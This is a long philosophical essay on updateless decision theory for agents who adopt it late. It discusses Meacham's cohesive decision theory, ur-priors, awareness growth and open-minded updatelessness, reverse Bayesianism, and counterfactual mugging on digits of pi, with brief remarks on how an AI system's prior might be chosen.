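The simplest choice for a late adopter is to act on the beliefs she has on the day she becomes updateless. She doesn't need to know anything about her past to do this, and it protects her against whatever she learns afterwards.

*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) discusses a betting example by the philosopher Frank Arntzenius that shows how much an agent can recover by acting on an earlier prior. The Yankees and the Red Sox play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. An evidential decision theorist always backs the Red Sox, because that bet leaves her a dollar better off whichever announcement she has heard. She can expect to lose nine of the ten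 bets and finish $7 down. If she had settled her bets before the predictor spoke, she would have backed the Yankees every time and expected to finish $7 up.

Suppose she becomes updateless just after the first announcement and takes her beliefs at that moment as her prior. She still backs the Red Sox in the first game, for an average loss of 70 cents, then backs the Yankees in the other nine, for an average gain of $6.30. Her average total is $5.60, so she gives up only $1.40.

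In a single mugging, however, she has already heard the one fact that matters, so acting on her present beliefs recovers none of the loss. It also means that two people with the same evidence and values would answer Omega differently just because one of them happened to come across updateless decision theory a day earlier.

### Cohesive decision theory

She could instead go back to her earliest beliefs. Meacham worked out a theory of this kind, apparently independently of the LessWrong discussions, while criticizing a defence of standard decision theory by Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne.

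Their defence concerns cases such as Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one by one over two minutes. She values each piece at its fraction of the apple, so the whole apple is worth 1 to her. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, which she values at −10. Taking or refusing any single piece doesn't change whether she takes infinitely many, so she is better off accepting each piece whatever she does about the rest. She therefore accepts them all and ends up with −9, as she could have foreseen. If she could have bound herself to stop after 100 pieces, she would have stayed in Eden with nearly the whole apple.

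Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blame Eve's inability to bind herself, not the theory she follows. Meacham calls the general claim the Binding Principle: a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. He rejects it because an Eve who can bind herself faces a different problem, and her success there doesn't excuse the theory's advice to an Eve who can't. He grants that the excuse would work if no theory could avoid disaster without binding, but some can, including one he constructs.

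Under *cohesive decision theory*, an agent does what she would have bound herself to do at the start. The theory ranks comprehensive strategies, which assign an act to every decision problem she might face, with her beliefs at the time counted as part of the problem. The value of a strategy s is

CoEU(s) = Σ_w ic(w : s) · iu(w),

where ic stands for her initial credences (degrees of belief), iu for her initial utilities, and ic(w : s) for the initial probability of world w if she follows s. The theory has an evidential and a causal form, depending on how that "if" is read. She works out which strategy has the highest value and does what it prescribes for the problem in front of her.

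A late adopter can start acting on her initial credences at any time, because doing so requires neither willpower nor an earlier commitment. If she initially thought Omega's coin was fair, she should pay according to the evidential form of the theory. Under the causal form, however, going back to her first beliefs gains her nothing if a predictor made its forecast before she was born, since no strategy of hers could have caused that forecast.

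Few people remember their first beliefs, and fewer would want to act on their first utilities. Meacham's second version uses her current utilities u and averages over what her initial credences might have been:

CoEU₂(s) = Σ_i cr(ic_i) Σ_w ic_i(w : s) · u(w).

Here cr(ic_i) is her present credence that she began with the credences ic_i. Suppose she is 70% sure that her initial probability of losing the toss was 0.5, and 30% sure that it was 0.95. Paying is then worth 0.7 × 450 + 0.3 × (−45) = $301.50, so she pays.

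Even perfect recall might not help, since an agent can know something from the start. Meacham imagines a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent's initial credences already encode what is in the boxes. This agent takes both boxes, even if she could have bound herself at the first moment of her existence. An AI system would be in a similar position if reports of Omega's toss had shaped it before it had any beliefs. Meacham also finds it arbitrary to use an agent's first credences rather than her last.

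### Objections to acting on initial credences

Meacham reports that several people asked him why an agent should do what seems reasonable by her initial credences rather than her current ones. He replies that if "reasonable" means maximizing expected utility by one's current credences, the question assumes its own answer, because it presupposes standard decision theory. If "reasonable" means what cohesive decision theory prescribes, the agent is already doing what is reasonable given what she now believes. He would judge cohesive decision theory by whether its prescriptions are intuitively correct.

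That is a fair reply to someone who just repeats the standard view, but it leaves the theory dependent on intuitions about cases, which are divided. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. Evidential and causal decision theorists take both and usually find only $1,000. The evidential form of cohesive decision theory tells the agent to take only the box that may hold the million, whatever she sees. This usually makes her a millionaire, but she gets nothing if the predictor mistakenly left that box empty. Meacham finds this counterintuitive. Yet Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, reports that many of the one-boxers in an undergraduate class came to agree that their reasoning also supported taking one box when both were transparent, because committing to one box makes it likely that the million will be there.

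Schwarz also describes a variant of Newcomb's Problem, Newcomb's Revenge, in which the predictor in effect gives the million to people it believes are disposed to two-box. The two cases look completely analogous to him. If an agent must have the same disposition in both, which disposition is better depends mainly on which predictor she was more likely to meet, and she needs a prior to judge that.

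A more practical difficulty is that cohesive decision theory evaluates each strategy as though the agent will stick to it. Meacham gives the example of an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. Under the theory, she should go, because her best strategy is to go and not drink.

A late adopter has already departed from the best strategy. In the earlier game of Chicken, where one rival in twenty was stubborn, under the theory she should dare. If her rivals have all committed to daring because she used to give way, she will crash. She could avoid this by comparing only strategies consistent with her past behavior, but Meacham's formula doesn't include that restriction.

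### What a reasonable agent would believe without evidence

Meacham prefers to replace the agent's first credences with her *ur-priors*, the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence. Objective Bayesians hold that these are the same for everyone, while subjective Bayesians allow them to differ. Meacham also reports Dennis Whitcomb's suggestion to use the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation.

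Acting on either an ideal subject's prior or an ur-prior would correct for a bad initial prior. The gloomy child's credence of 0.95 violates the Principal Principle, which ties an agent's beliefs about an event to her beliefs about its chance, so an ideal subject who knew the coin was fair would have assigned 0.5. Ur-priors can also recover more of what late adoption loses than any actual state of belief can, because they contain no evidence that could rule out a prize.

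It is difficult to find out what an agent's ur-priors are. In *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, Meacham distinguishes three things philosophers have meant by the term: an agent's first credences, any function that fits her credences and evidence over time, and a function representing her evidential standards. Each can also be required to satisfy norms such as the Principal Principle, and Meacham considers evidential standards that do so especially promising.

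An updateless agent needs more than a function that fits her credences over time, because she also needs to know how probable her evidence itself was. A being that has known since it came into existence that it lost Omega's toss might have an ur-prior that gives that loss a probability of 0.5, or one that gives it 0.95. Both can produce exactly the same beliefs once the loss is known, so the being's history can't show which ur-prior is its own. Yet it would pay if it acted on the first and refuse if it acted on the second. An updateful agent can ignore this difference because she uses only probabilities given her evidence.

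A late adopter also can't reliably identify her prior by imagining herself without her evidence. Meacham borrows an example from Patrick Maher about an author who knows that her work is popular and takes this as evidence that it is important. If she did not know it was popular, she would not regard popularity as evidence of importance. Removing the evidence would also change her standards for judging it, so her evidence and her prior are hard to separate.

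In a simple mugging, she doesn't have to separate everything. Let E be what she would know whether she had won or lost, such as that the coin is fair and Omega is honest. Suppose that her answer to Omega makes a difference only in worlds where E is true. By the original prior P0, paying is then worth

1,000 · P0(E and won) − 100 · P0(E and lost)

dollars more than refusing. Dividing by P0(E) doesn't change the sign, so all that matters is how likely she was to win or lose given E. She can keep everything she knows about coins and about Omega and set aside only the result of the toss. Her beliefs on the morning of the toss will then give the same answer as her ur-priors.

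The candidate priors give different answers when she learned the decisive fact long ago. They can also differ if predictors in worlds where E is false respond to what she would do here, as No-mega might. Even in the standard story, somebody has to decide what belongs in E. Demski points out in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that people often describe counterfactual mugging by saying that the coin has already landed against you. The 50–50 prior is an extrapolation from that description, and he thinks extrapolating such priors is extremely important.

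### Choosing a prior after the facts

An agent who picks her prior after losing the toss can pick one that suits her. By her current beliefs, the most attractive priors are those that put the probability of losing above 10/11, because they let her keep the $100. She could then call herself updateless while doing what she would have done anyway. Omega would foresee this and give her nothing if she won.

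Known chances limit this freedom. Nobody who accepts that the coin was fair can defend a prior of 0.95. But many questions have no known chance. In Chicken, always daring is the better policy only if fewer than one rival in ten is stubborn. A driver who has just seen her rival commit might persuade herself that she had always thought one in eight was stubborn, and it would be hard to prove her wrong.

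A late adopter can test herself by asking whether she would have chosen the same prior had the facts turned out differently. If she would have said 0.5 after winning and 0.95 after losing, she isn't going back to a prior. To pass the test, she needs a rule for selecting priors that does not depend on the outcome, and other people will trust the rule more if she can show that it existed beforehand. If she has no such record of her own, she can sometimes borrow one, such as the betting odds published before the event.

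This makes an honest choice possible, but it doesn't give an updateful agent a motive for making it.

### Forgetting as a trade

Nesov treats choosing a prior as choosing how much to forget. Forgetting something would make you a different, more ignorant agent, but you can instead keep your knowledge, work out what she would decide, and follow her decision. Updateless choice then resembles *acausal trade*, in which parties who cannot affect or contact each other each do their part because they expect the other to do likewise. On Nesov's view, you choose which agent to follow based on who she is, before looking at what she decides.

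In counterfactual mugging, the natural choice is to follow your self from before the coin toss, because the version of you that won shares that past. Going further back lets you coordinate with more distant versions of yourself, but Nesov sees two dangers. A self that knows too little may be unable to work out a policy, or even to write one down. Your preferences may also not survive the loss of memory, so that this earlier self wants nothing you recognize.

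Demski considers treating possible worlds as parties to a bargain, but notes that in counterfactual mugging the world that benefits has nothing to offer the one that pays. The agent who pays would have a reason to join only if a larger deal also gave her something.

A commenter on *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* takes forgetting further by imagining an agent that has just woken up and hasn't yet observed the world or its own utility function, which lies before it in a sealed envelope. Before opening the envelope, the agent could commit to cooperating with every other agent that ever wakes up in this position and is clever enough to see the choice. An agent that made this commitment would later refuse to kill a sleeping agent of the same kind for five dollars. In a footnote, Meacham sketches a related theory that assigns a strategy to every possible agent and ranks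 these assignments using a single objective ur-prior.

For a late adopter, the envelope is already open. She knows what she values and can see that the five dollars would be hers. To refuse the money, she has to honour an agreement that she would have made only before she knew what she wanted.

### The designers' prior and the human prior

The designers of an AI system could have it use the beliefs they held when they built it. The system would then choose its policy without using anything it later learned that they had not known, but it would still treat whatever they already knew as settled. If they had seen four of the twenty coins in the earlier example, the system would refuse to pay on any of those four that had lost, and its expected total would be $7,200 instead of $9,000. The designers would also have to agree on their beliefs and state them precisely enough for the system to use.

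Demski explores this option in a dialogue. He supposes that researchers have found the correct human utility function, know how to build a working updateless AI, and only have to choose its prior. His imaginary opponent proposes using exactly our own prior, because a broader one would make the AI sacrifice value for the sake of worlds we don't believe in, and one with too much knowledge built in would make it turn down trades we would happily make. Since nobody knows precisely what our prior is, the opponent suggests that the AI estimate it by studying people.

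An AI that is updateless about that estimate as well can do badly. Suppose the human prior is either P1 or P2, and humans can't tell which, but a superintelligent AI will be able to. Suppose also that if it is P1, choosing policies by an even mixture of the two would lead to what people would consider a catastrophe. The AI should clearly find out which prior is the human one and then use it. Demski argues that people are in the same position, because we are still learning which prior we endorse, and so we shouldn't bind ourselves to our present best guess.

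Cousin_it objected that an ordinary updateless agent can already learn such things, because its policy can depend on what it finds. Suppose an AI thinks people are equally likely to value rainbows or puppies. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. The AI will choose to learn which they value, because finding out and then making the right thing is worth 95 on average, whereas always making rainbows is worth 50.

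Demski replied that this works only if each hypothesis assigns value only to what happens in the world where it is true. Suppose instead that rainbows count equally in both worlds under the rainbow hypothesis, and puppies count equally in both under the puppy hypothesis. Always making rainbows is then worth ½ × 200 = 100, while first finding out what people value is still worth 95. So the AI will keep making rainbows even after it learns that people want puppies.

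Meacham's second formula combines learning with updateless choice in roughly the way Demski wants. The weight cr(ic_i) on each candidate prior changes as the agent learns which one was hers, but she still uses the candidates themselves to choose a strategy. An AI could use the same structure for P1 and P2. Soto sees no guarantee that such learning is safe. A predictor could make an offer that depends on which prior turns out to be the human one, and an AI that had already found out would refuse to pay, just like someone who has seen the coin. To prove clean results, Demski is willing to assume that this doesn't happen, provided the resulting theory still behaves fairly sensibly if it does.

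All this assumes that there is something to learn about which prior is right. Dai is not sure that priors are subjective, and he thinks that what they should contain is a question for philosophy. He doubts that a new account of learning would answer it.

Kosoy thinks the prior is clearly subjective, within limits. She expects there to be a correct class of priors, but no single correct prior within it. Any two priors μ and ν in the class would satisfy μ ≤ Cν and ν ≤ Cμ for some constant C. Agents with a given prior will tend to do well in universes typical of that prior, and no prior does best in every universe. For an AI, she would combine learning the user's prior with an intuitively appealing measure of how complex a hypothesis is. Learning alone isn't enough, because the AI needs some prior of its own before it can learn the user's. She claims that different reasonable measures of complexity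 would lead to similar results.

That claim is more plausible for an agent that keeps updating than for one that doesn't. The priors 0.5 and 0.95 for losing Omega's toss are equivalent in her sense, with C = 10. An agent that updates can usually ignore a factor of ten, because modest evidence will outweigh it. An updateless agent never uses evidence to correct the weights it uses to choose its policy, so the same factor determines whether it pays.

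Demski's own position lies between theirs. He thinks that choosing a prior requires some standard other than accuracy. The most accurate belief about Omega's coin is that it landed the way it did, and an agent with that prior would refuse to pay. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* argues that the absurd behaviour updateless decision theory can justify comes from the priors. Demski could agree that a bad prior leads to absurd behaviour and still hold that some priors are better than others.

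By his standard, a coin toss is fair if he can naturally see it as one of a sequence in which heads and tails come up about equally often, with no other pattern that someone of his limited intelligence could exploit. An agent who has just lost to Omega can still apply this standard, and it gives her a prior of 0.5. The standard is less helpful to a driver who has never met drivers like her rivals and wants to know how many of them she should have expected to be stubborn.

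## Revising the prior when new possibilities come to mind

That driver has at least thought of stubborn rivals, who dare no matter what she does. Another driver might settle on a policy without having thought of such people, and think of them only when one is driving straight at her. Her earlier beliefs gave stubborn rivals no probability, so she can't work out how many to expect by going back to those beliefs.

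### Why a new idea is not new evidence

Philosophers call it *awareness growth* when someone comes to conceive of a possibility that previously had no place in her beliefs. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson count a person as aware of a possibility only if she could take it into account in her decision without further evidence or reflection. In this sense, nineteenth-century physicists were unaware of special relativity, and someone who knows what a surprise party is can still be unaware of that possibility if she doesn't think of it when she needs to.

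Bayes' rule can't handle the discovery of a new possibility. Suppose you think that tomorrow will be either rainy, with probability 0.8, or snowy, with probability 0.2. These add up to 1, so if it then occurs to you that tomorrow might be misty instead, mist has a probability of zero, and conditioning on evidence can never raise it. Steele and Stefánsson explain in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that awareness growth changes the set of possibilities, whereas ordinary learning changes only the probabilities within a fixed set.

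Adding mist to the list is an *expansion*, because mist is an alternative to the possibilities already on it. If you instead notice that a rainy day could be humid or not, you have divided an old possibility into finer ones, which is a *refinement*.

If an updateless agent's prior leaves out a possible world, that world doesn't affect how she ranks policies, so she may choose a policy that would be disastrous in it. If she then never revises her prior, she will follow that policy even after she thinks of that world.

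### Open-minded and closed-minded agents

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin distinguish two ways an updateless agent can respond when new possibilities come to mind. A *closed-minded* agent ignores them and keeps to her plan. An *open-minded* agent works out what prior she should have had at the outset if she had been aware of everything she is now. She then follows the policy that is best according to this wider prior, among those that fit what she has already done.

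An AI system that becomes updateless early because of a commitment race may not yet have thought of the ideas of fairness its bargaining partners might hold. If it is closed-minded, its policy will never take those ideas into account.

A closed-minded agent can also end up without instructions if she learns of a rule that makes her planned act impossible. Macé and colleagues don't consider this a serious problem, since she could follow the nearest plan that is still possible, or be open-minded in just those cases.

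Counterfactual mugging shows why a late adopter might need an open mind. Suppose an agent became updateless last year but had never imagined an offer like Omega's. Her prior contains no worlds in which Omega tosses a coin. Omega now tells her that she has lost the toss and asks for $100. If she is open-minded, she considers what probability she should have given to losing such a toss. If she settles on one half, paying has an expected value of $450, so she pays.

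The revised prior still includes what she had learned before becoming updateless, though. Macé and colleagues take the prior from the moment the agent decides to become updateless and add only the possibilities she had failed to consider. If she became updateless after hearing that she had lost, the loss would still be certain under her revised prior, and she would refuse.

### Alice and the predictor who moves first

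Macé and colleagues develop their proposal using a game of Chicken with the same payoffs as before. A predictor moves first, and Alice sees his move before making her own. A *normal* predictor dares only if he foresees that she will swerve in response. He is like the calculating rivals in the earlier game, except that his forecasts are perfect.

At first, Alice believes that all predictors are normal. Her best policy is then to dare whatever the predictor does, because a normal predictor will foresee this and swerve, and she will get 0. She adopts this policy, but the predictor dares. She had thought this impossible, and it makes her think of a predictor who dares whatever her policy is. Macé and colleagues call him "crazy", but he is the same rival as in the earlier examples, and "stubborn" is a better word because he need not be irrational. He might have committed himself because of a principle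 of fairness that she hadn't thought of.

A closed-minded Alice dares and crashes, whereas an open-minded Alice asks what probability p she should have given to stubborn predictors before the game began. A policy of daring gets her −10 against a stubborn predictor and 0 against a normal one, for an average of −10p. A policy of swerving gets her −1 against either, since the normal predictor foresees the swerve and dares, as the stubborn one does. Swerving is better if p is greater than 1/10, as in the earlier game.

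At p = 0.2, the calculation looks like this.

| Alice's policy if he dares | Normal predictor (80%) | Stubborn predictor (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0 | −10 | −2 |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 |

So she swerves. A closed-minded Alice who dares gives up 1 on average when judged by the wider prior, but nothing when judged by her original prior, which did not include stubborn predictors.

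An updateful Alice swerves once she sees the predictor dare, because she would lose 10 in a crash and only 1 by swerving. An open-minded Alice decides based on what p should have been. If she settles on 0.05, daring is worth −0.5 and she dares, even with the predictor already driving at her. His dare gave her the idea of stubborn predictors, but she doesn't treat it as evidence that they are common.

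Macé and colleagues' definition of a stubborn predictor also covers one who dares because he wrongly expects Alice to swerve. So p may be close to 1 for a late adopter whose rivals still expect her to give way because she used to. If she is open-minded and had overlooked this possibility, she should swerve once she thinks of it.

### Exploiting an open mind

Suppose Alice would set p at 0.2 if she thought of stubborn predictors. A normal predictor can foresee that if he dares, she will be surprised, think of stubborn predictors, revise her prior, and swerve. So he dares, and she gets −1. If he had known she was closed-minded, he would have swerved and she would have got 0.

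Macé and colleagues call an agent *exploitable* if an adversary's best policy makes her aware of something new, and the policy she then considers best gives her less against him than her old policy would have.

Open-minded updatelessness has two versions. In the *ex ante* optimal version, the agent always follows the policy that is best by her revised prior. In the unexploitable version, she does the same unless revising her policy would make her exploitable, in which case she keeps to a policy she found acceptable before her awareness grew.

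No agent can always have both properties, as the table shows. At p = 0.2, the best policy by Alice's revised prior is to swerve, and normal predictors exploit it. Daring is the only policy that they can't exploit and that her original prior allowed, but it is worth −2, compared with −1 for swerving. She can't dare against normal predictors and swerve against stubborn ones, because when she sees a dare she doesn't know which kind she is facing.

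Macé and colleagues prefer the *ex ante* optimal version because they think the other one puts too much weight on avoiding exploitation. At p = 0.2, Alice loses 1 against each normal predictor by swerving, or 0.8 on average, but saves 9 against each stubborn predictor, or 1.8 on average. If she really believes that p should have been 0.2, she should accept the smaller loss. She also does no worse against a normal predictor than if she had thought of stubborn ones before the game, because she would have planned to swerve then too, and he would have dared.

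The main objection to letting an updateless agent revise her prior is that it gives her rivals a new way to influence her. Being updateless was supposed to stop rivals from influencing her by showing her their commitments. If seeing a strange commitment makes her revise her prior, rivals have a reason to make strange commitments, and the commitment race starts again.

Suppose Alice assigns a probability of 4% to each new kind of stubborn predictor she thinks of. One might be too proud to swerve, another might have a jammed steering column, and a third might think that fairness entitles him to the road. If she thinks of only one kind, daring is worth −0.4, so she dares. If she thinks of all three, p is 12% and daring is worth −1.2, so she swerves. A normal predictor could then safely dare if he could get her to think of all three.

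A defender of open-mindedness can reply that such a predictor has only told Alice things she would have wanted to consider from the start. If stubborn predictors should have had a probability of 12%, her earlier policy of daring was a mistake. This is a good reply if she can judge what p should have been without being swayed by the predictor in front of her. She could ask whether she would have chosen the same p after reading about stubborn predictors in a book. But she may find it hard to answer honestly with a car coming towards her, and her opponent can choose which possibilities to bring up.

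### Keeping the old ratios

Alice's decision therefore depends on how she sets p. Macé and colleagues leave this open, although they would like agents to have principles for assigning priors to any set of possibilities. A principle of indifference would divide the probability equally between normal and stubborn predictors, making p one half and daring worth −5. They consider this unrealistic. Alice would do better to think about how predictors come to be normal or stubborn, for example by asking what kinds of evolutionary process might produce a preference for crashing.

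The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø introduced the best-known rule for awareness growth, *reverse Bayesianism*. It requires the agent to keep the ratios between the probabilities of her old possibilities. In the weather example, rain was four times as likely as snow. If she gives mist a probability of 0.25, she divides the remaining 0.75 in the same ratio, so rain gets 0.6 and snow gets 0.15. The rule is called "reverse" because conditioning on "not misty" would take her back to 0.8 and 0.2.

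The rule doesn't set how much probability the new possibility should get. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) point out in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* that it doesn't fully determine the revised probabilities, and they propose a further assumption to narrow them down. Alice originally believed in only one kind of predictor, so she has no ratio to keep, and the rule doesn't constrain p at all.

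Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, shows that reverse Bayesianism also gives wrong answers. Suppose you are staying with Bob, who rents a room from a landlord living in the same flat, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You give "the landlord is singing" and "Bob is singing" a probability of 0.5 each. Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, so you also give "a tenant is singing" a probability of 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. Under reverse Bayesianism, "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" must remain equally likely, so the probability that the other tenant is singing has to be zero.

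Applying the rule only to possibilities that exclude each other doesn't help. The landlord and "a tenant" exclude each other, so they stay at 0.5 each. The landlord and Bob also exclude each other, so Bob stays at 0.5, which again leaves nothing for the other tenant.

It seems more sensible to keep only the landlord and Bob equally likely, for example by giving one third to each of the three people. But Mahtani's second case has the same form and calls for a different answer. You are about to see a fair ten-pence coin tossed, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. Then you learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. You should keep heads at 0.5, because you know that the coin is fair, and divide the other half between the lion and Stonehenge. If you instead kept heads and the lion equally likely and gave Stonehenge 0.1, heads would fall to 0.45. Since the two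 cases have the same form, you have to know something about coins and flats to tell which ratio to keep.

Steele and Stefánsson object to reverse Bayesianism because becoming aware of a new possibility can change how likely the old ones seem relative to each other. Suppose you see your partner going into your best friend's house after saying she had to work late, and you conclude that the two are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for you. You now think an affair is less likely relative to their just being good friends, and it would be odd to call this change irrational.

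They give a similar example of refinement. You are going to a foreign film that you think could be a thriller or a comedy, and you realize that the difficulty of the language will matter to you. You know the cinema's owner likes simple things, and you associate simple language with thrillers, so you become more confident that the film is a thriller.

A defender of the rule could say that you first become aware of the party while keeping the old ratios and then change the ratios in a separate act of learning. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing happens to prompt this second change. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, divides awareness growth differently. He thinks Mahtani's cases show that we need an account of how a person's set of possibilities changes before we can say how she should extend her beliefs to the new set.

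An agent can also let a new idea undermine its trust in the prior itself. Schipper (2025) shows that a person who has even slight doubts about her prior may not appear to keep the old ratios. In his extension of the rule, she has different degrees of confidence in several possible priors and acts on the one she trusts most, which can change when she becomes aware of something new.

### What the arguments for conditioning support

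If examples don't yield a rule for awareness growth, the arguments for Bayes' rule might. In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, Pettigrew tries to extend six of these arguments to cover it. All six support conditioning on new evidence, but between them they support three different norms for new possibilities.

In two of the arguments, the best plan for revising your beliefs is the one with the highest expected value by your present beliefs. To calculate that value, you need a probability for each thing you might learn. But you can't assign probabilities to the particular ideas that might occur to you, because as soon as you list them, they have occurred to you. These arguments therefore place no constraint on your new beliefs, a result Pettigrew calls Anything Goes.

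Two others rest on the principle that your beliefs and your plans for revising them should not together guarantee you a loss. This requires your present probabilities to be a weighted average of those you might adopt, a requirement Pettigrew calls the Weak Reflection Principle. But strange plans can satisfy it. Suppose you think your friend Jan is equally likely to be on the left or on the right. You plan to lower the probability of the left to 5/12 if you come to distinguish socialists from communists, and to raise it to 7/12 if you come to distinguish two kinds of conservative. The average is still 1/2, so the plan satisfies the principle, although you have no reason for either change.

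The remaining two arguments use your old beliefs to evaluate the candidates for your new ones. For a refinement, they support Conservatism, the rule that you should keep the probabilities of all your old possibilities. Pettigrew finds this too strict. You might have given one third each to Jan's being a liberal, a centrist or a conservative because you knew nothing about her. If you then learn that there are two kinds of liberal, you could reasonably give one quarter to each of the four positions, which raises the probability that she is a liberal from one third to one half. For an expansion, these arguments again support nothing stronger than Anything Goes, because your old beliefs didn't cover all the possibilities.

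Pettigrew concludes that becoming aware of a new possibility can make your old beliefs lose their authority. This typically happens when you realize that, had you been aware of it from the beginning, you would have started with different beliefs and so would have different ones now. It usually affects only some of your beliefs. Discovering a new political position might change your beliefs about Jan's politics, but not about how many white rhinos are left.

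This is close to the question an open-minded agent asks about her prior. But Pettigrew is describing when people abandon their beliefs, and he denies that there are norms for when they should. He also thinks that more than one set of beliefs can be a rational response to the same evidence. For Alice, considering a stubborn predictor is an expansion, the case where the arguments constrain her least. If p = 0.05 and p = 0.2 are both reasonable, she can reasonably dare or swerve. An updateful Alice doesn't have to choose between them, because she swerves at either value once the predictor dares.

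### Leaving room for the unknown

Alice might have avoided some of this by giving a probability in advance to "a kind of predictor I haven't thought of". Philosophers call such a possibility a *catch-all*. Many distrust catch-alls and conclude that orthodox Bayesianism can't accommodate awareness growth. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson argues that it can, and that awareness growth is always a refinement, in which a person becomes able to draw distinctions she couldn't draw before.

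If Alice had given her catch-all a probability of 5% and kept to it, she could have assigned stubborn predictors at most 5% when she thought of them, and she would have kept daring. A normal predictor could not have exploited her by suggesting one new kind after another, because all the new kinds would have had to share that 5%. But this protection depends on how accurate her original guess was. If 20% of predictors are in fact stubborn, she keeps daring and crashes in one game out of five.

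She would also have to decide how good or bad each policy would be if the catch-all turned out to be true. In *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning* (2022), Steele and Stefánsson address this difficulty with the example of someone who is deciding whether to have a child and expects parenthood to show her things she can't yet imagine. They propose that she defer to a future self who is more aware but otherwise just like her. If she thinks this self would value some outcome of parenthood at 10 with probability 0.7 and at −5 with probability 0.3, she should now value it at 7 − 1.5 = 5.5. The proposal doesn't apply if she expects to change in other ways that would make her judgement worse.

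### When an agent would want to close its mind

An agent who defers to her more aware self in this way has a reason to stay open-minded. Macé and colleagues think she would want to become closed-minded only if being open-minded might take more computation, lead her to beliefs or preferences that she doesn't now endorse, or cause others to treat her differently.

The effort of computation could matter in a game that leaves little time to think. At p = 0.2, Alice gains 1 on average by revising her policy, so revising isn't worthwhile if the effort of working out the new prior outweighs that gain.

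Alice's distrust of her later beliefs could matter even if thinking took no time or effort. Suppose she has a catch-all and thinks about 5% of predictors will dare whatever she does, for reasons she can't yet imagine. She also knows that she is easily impressed, and that on seeing a predictor dare she would probably put p at one half. If she stays open-minded, she will swerve every time and get −1. If she closes her mind and always dares, she can expect −0.5. If she trusted herself to put p at 5%, she could stay open-minded and still dare, so she would have nothing to gain by closing her mind.

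Alice has a reason to fix her policy, and not revise it when new possibilities occur to her, if others can predict a fixed policy more easily than one she may revise. A normal predictor will swerve for Alice only if he can tell that she will dare. If he can read a fixed table but can't foresee what she will do after a new idea occurs to her, he may dare when she leaves her table open to revision. She might therefore fix it to make her commitment credible, even if she trusts her own judgement completely. But she will then keep to the table even if she later thinks of a kind of predictor that makes it a bad one. If she fixes it when she has considered only a few kinds, she is more likely to have missed one that matters.

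## Which computations to treat as unknown

Finishing a calculation can also change an agent's beliefs, even when she has seen nothing new and had no new ideas. If she would have done better by committing to a policy before she knew the result, she faces the same problem as someone who has seen Omega's coin. She must decide whether to choose her policy as though she had never done the calculation.

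### A mugging on a digit of pi

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Nesov replaces the coin with a digit of pi. Omega tells you that the 10,000th decimal digit is 8 and asks for $100 because 8 is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given you a prize, provided you would have paid if it were even. If you have never computed the digit, you consider odd and even equally likely before Omega tells you. With a $1,000 prize, the policy of paying then has an expected value of $450, as it did with the coin.

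The argument for paying assumes that Omega didn't pick the 10,000th digit because it is even. If Omega plays only when it knows you will lose, the policy of paying is worth −$100. Omega could reassure you by asking you to choose the digit's position before it explains the game.

Most theories of rational choice cannot model this case. They assume *logical omniscience*, meaning that an agent can carry out every relevant computation, as Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) point out in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*. A logically omniscient agent is certain from the start that the digit is even, so she never has a prior that makes paying look good. Oesterheld and colleagues drop the assumption and develop a theory for agents that repeatedly face decisions such as bets on remote digits of pi.

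Nesov challenges the intuition that a coin could have landed either way but a mathematical truth could not have been otherwise. An agent can give both outcomes of a toss equal weight even when she knows how the coin landed, and she could treat a digit of pi the same way. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* takes this idea to an uncomfortable conclusion. If an AI can bet on digits of pi, consistency seems to require it to keep one "logical prior" forever. It would then keep paying Omega even when the answer was as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

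### Why a digit is harder than a coin

An agent can avoid being influenced by a coin if she chooses her whole table of responses before looking at the coin. But a digit of pi can influence her even if she never observes it, because she may compute it while working out which table is best. She will then choose a table in which she refuses to pay when the digit is even.

The size of the table is another obstacle. *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* contrasts two kinds of agent. A logically omniscient agent learns only from observation, so it is as powerful at the start as it will ever be, and it can choose a simple policy that its later selves follow without thinking. An agent that learns mathematics over time can't do this, because its early self cannot hold a table with a row for everything its later selves might calculate. It has to hand control to a more powerful program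 that it doesn't understand, much as people do when they build an AI system more capable than themselves.

A late adopter has also been calculating all her life. Nesov thinks she can isolate the 10,000th digit fairly easily, because everything she knows about it comes from a single procedure. He expects a fact such as 1 being odd to be much harder to isolate, because it affects far more of her thinking. She can't treat all of arithmetic as unknown, since she needs it to work out that paying is worth $450. Between the digit and basic arithmetic are conclusions that have shaped how she reasons, such as those about why rivals make threats. She may not remember reaching them, so she may be unable to list the ones to set aside.

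### Letting a weaker agent choose the program

The standard construction starts from a version of the agent with very little computing power. This weak version chooses a policy for responding to the results of computations that are too hard for it. The policy can be a single program that carries out the hard computations and then selects the act. A stronger version of the agent runs the program.

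In the mugging, the weak version can't compute the digit, so it assigns a probability of one half to the digit being even. It chooses a program that pays if Omega asks, so the strong version pays even though it knows the digit is 8.

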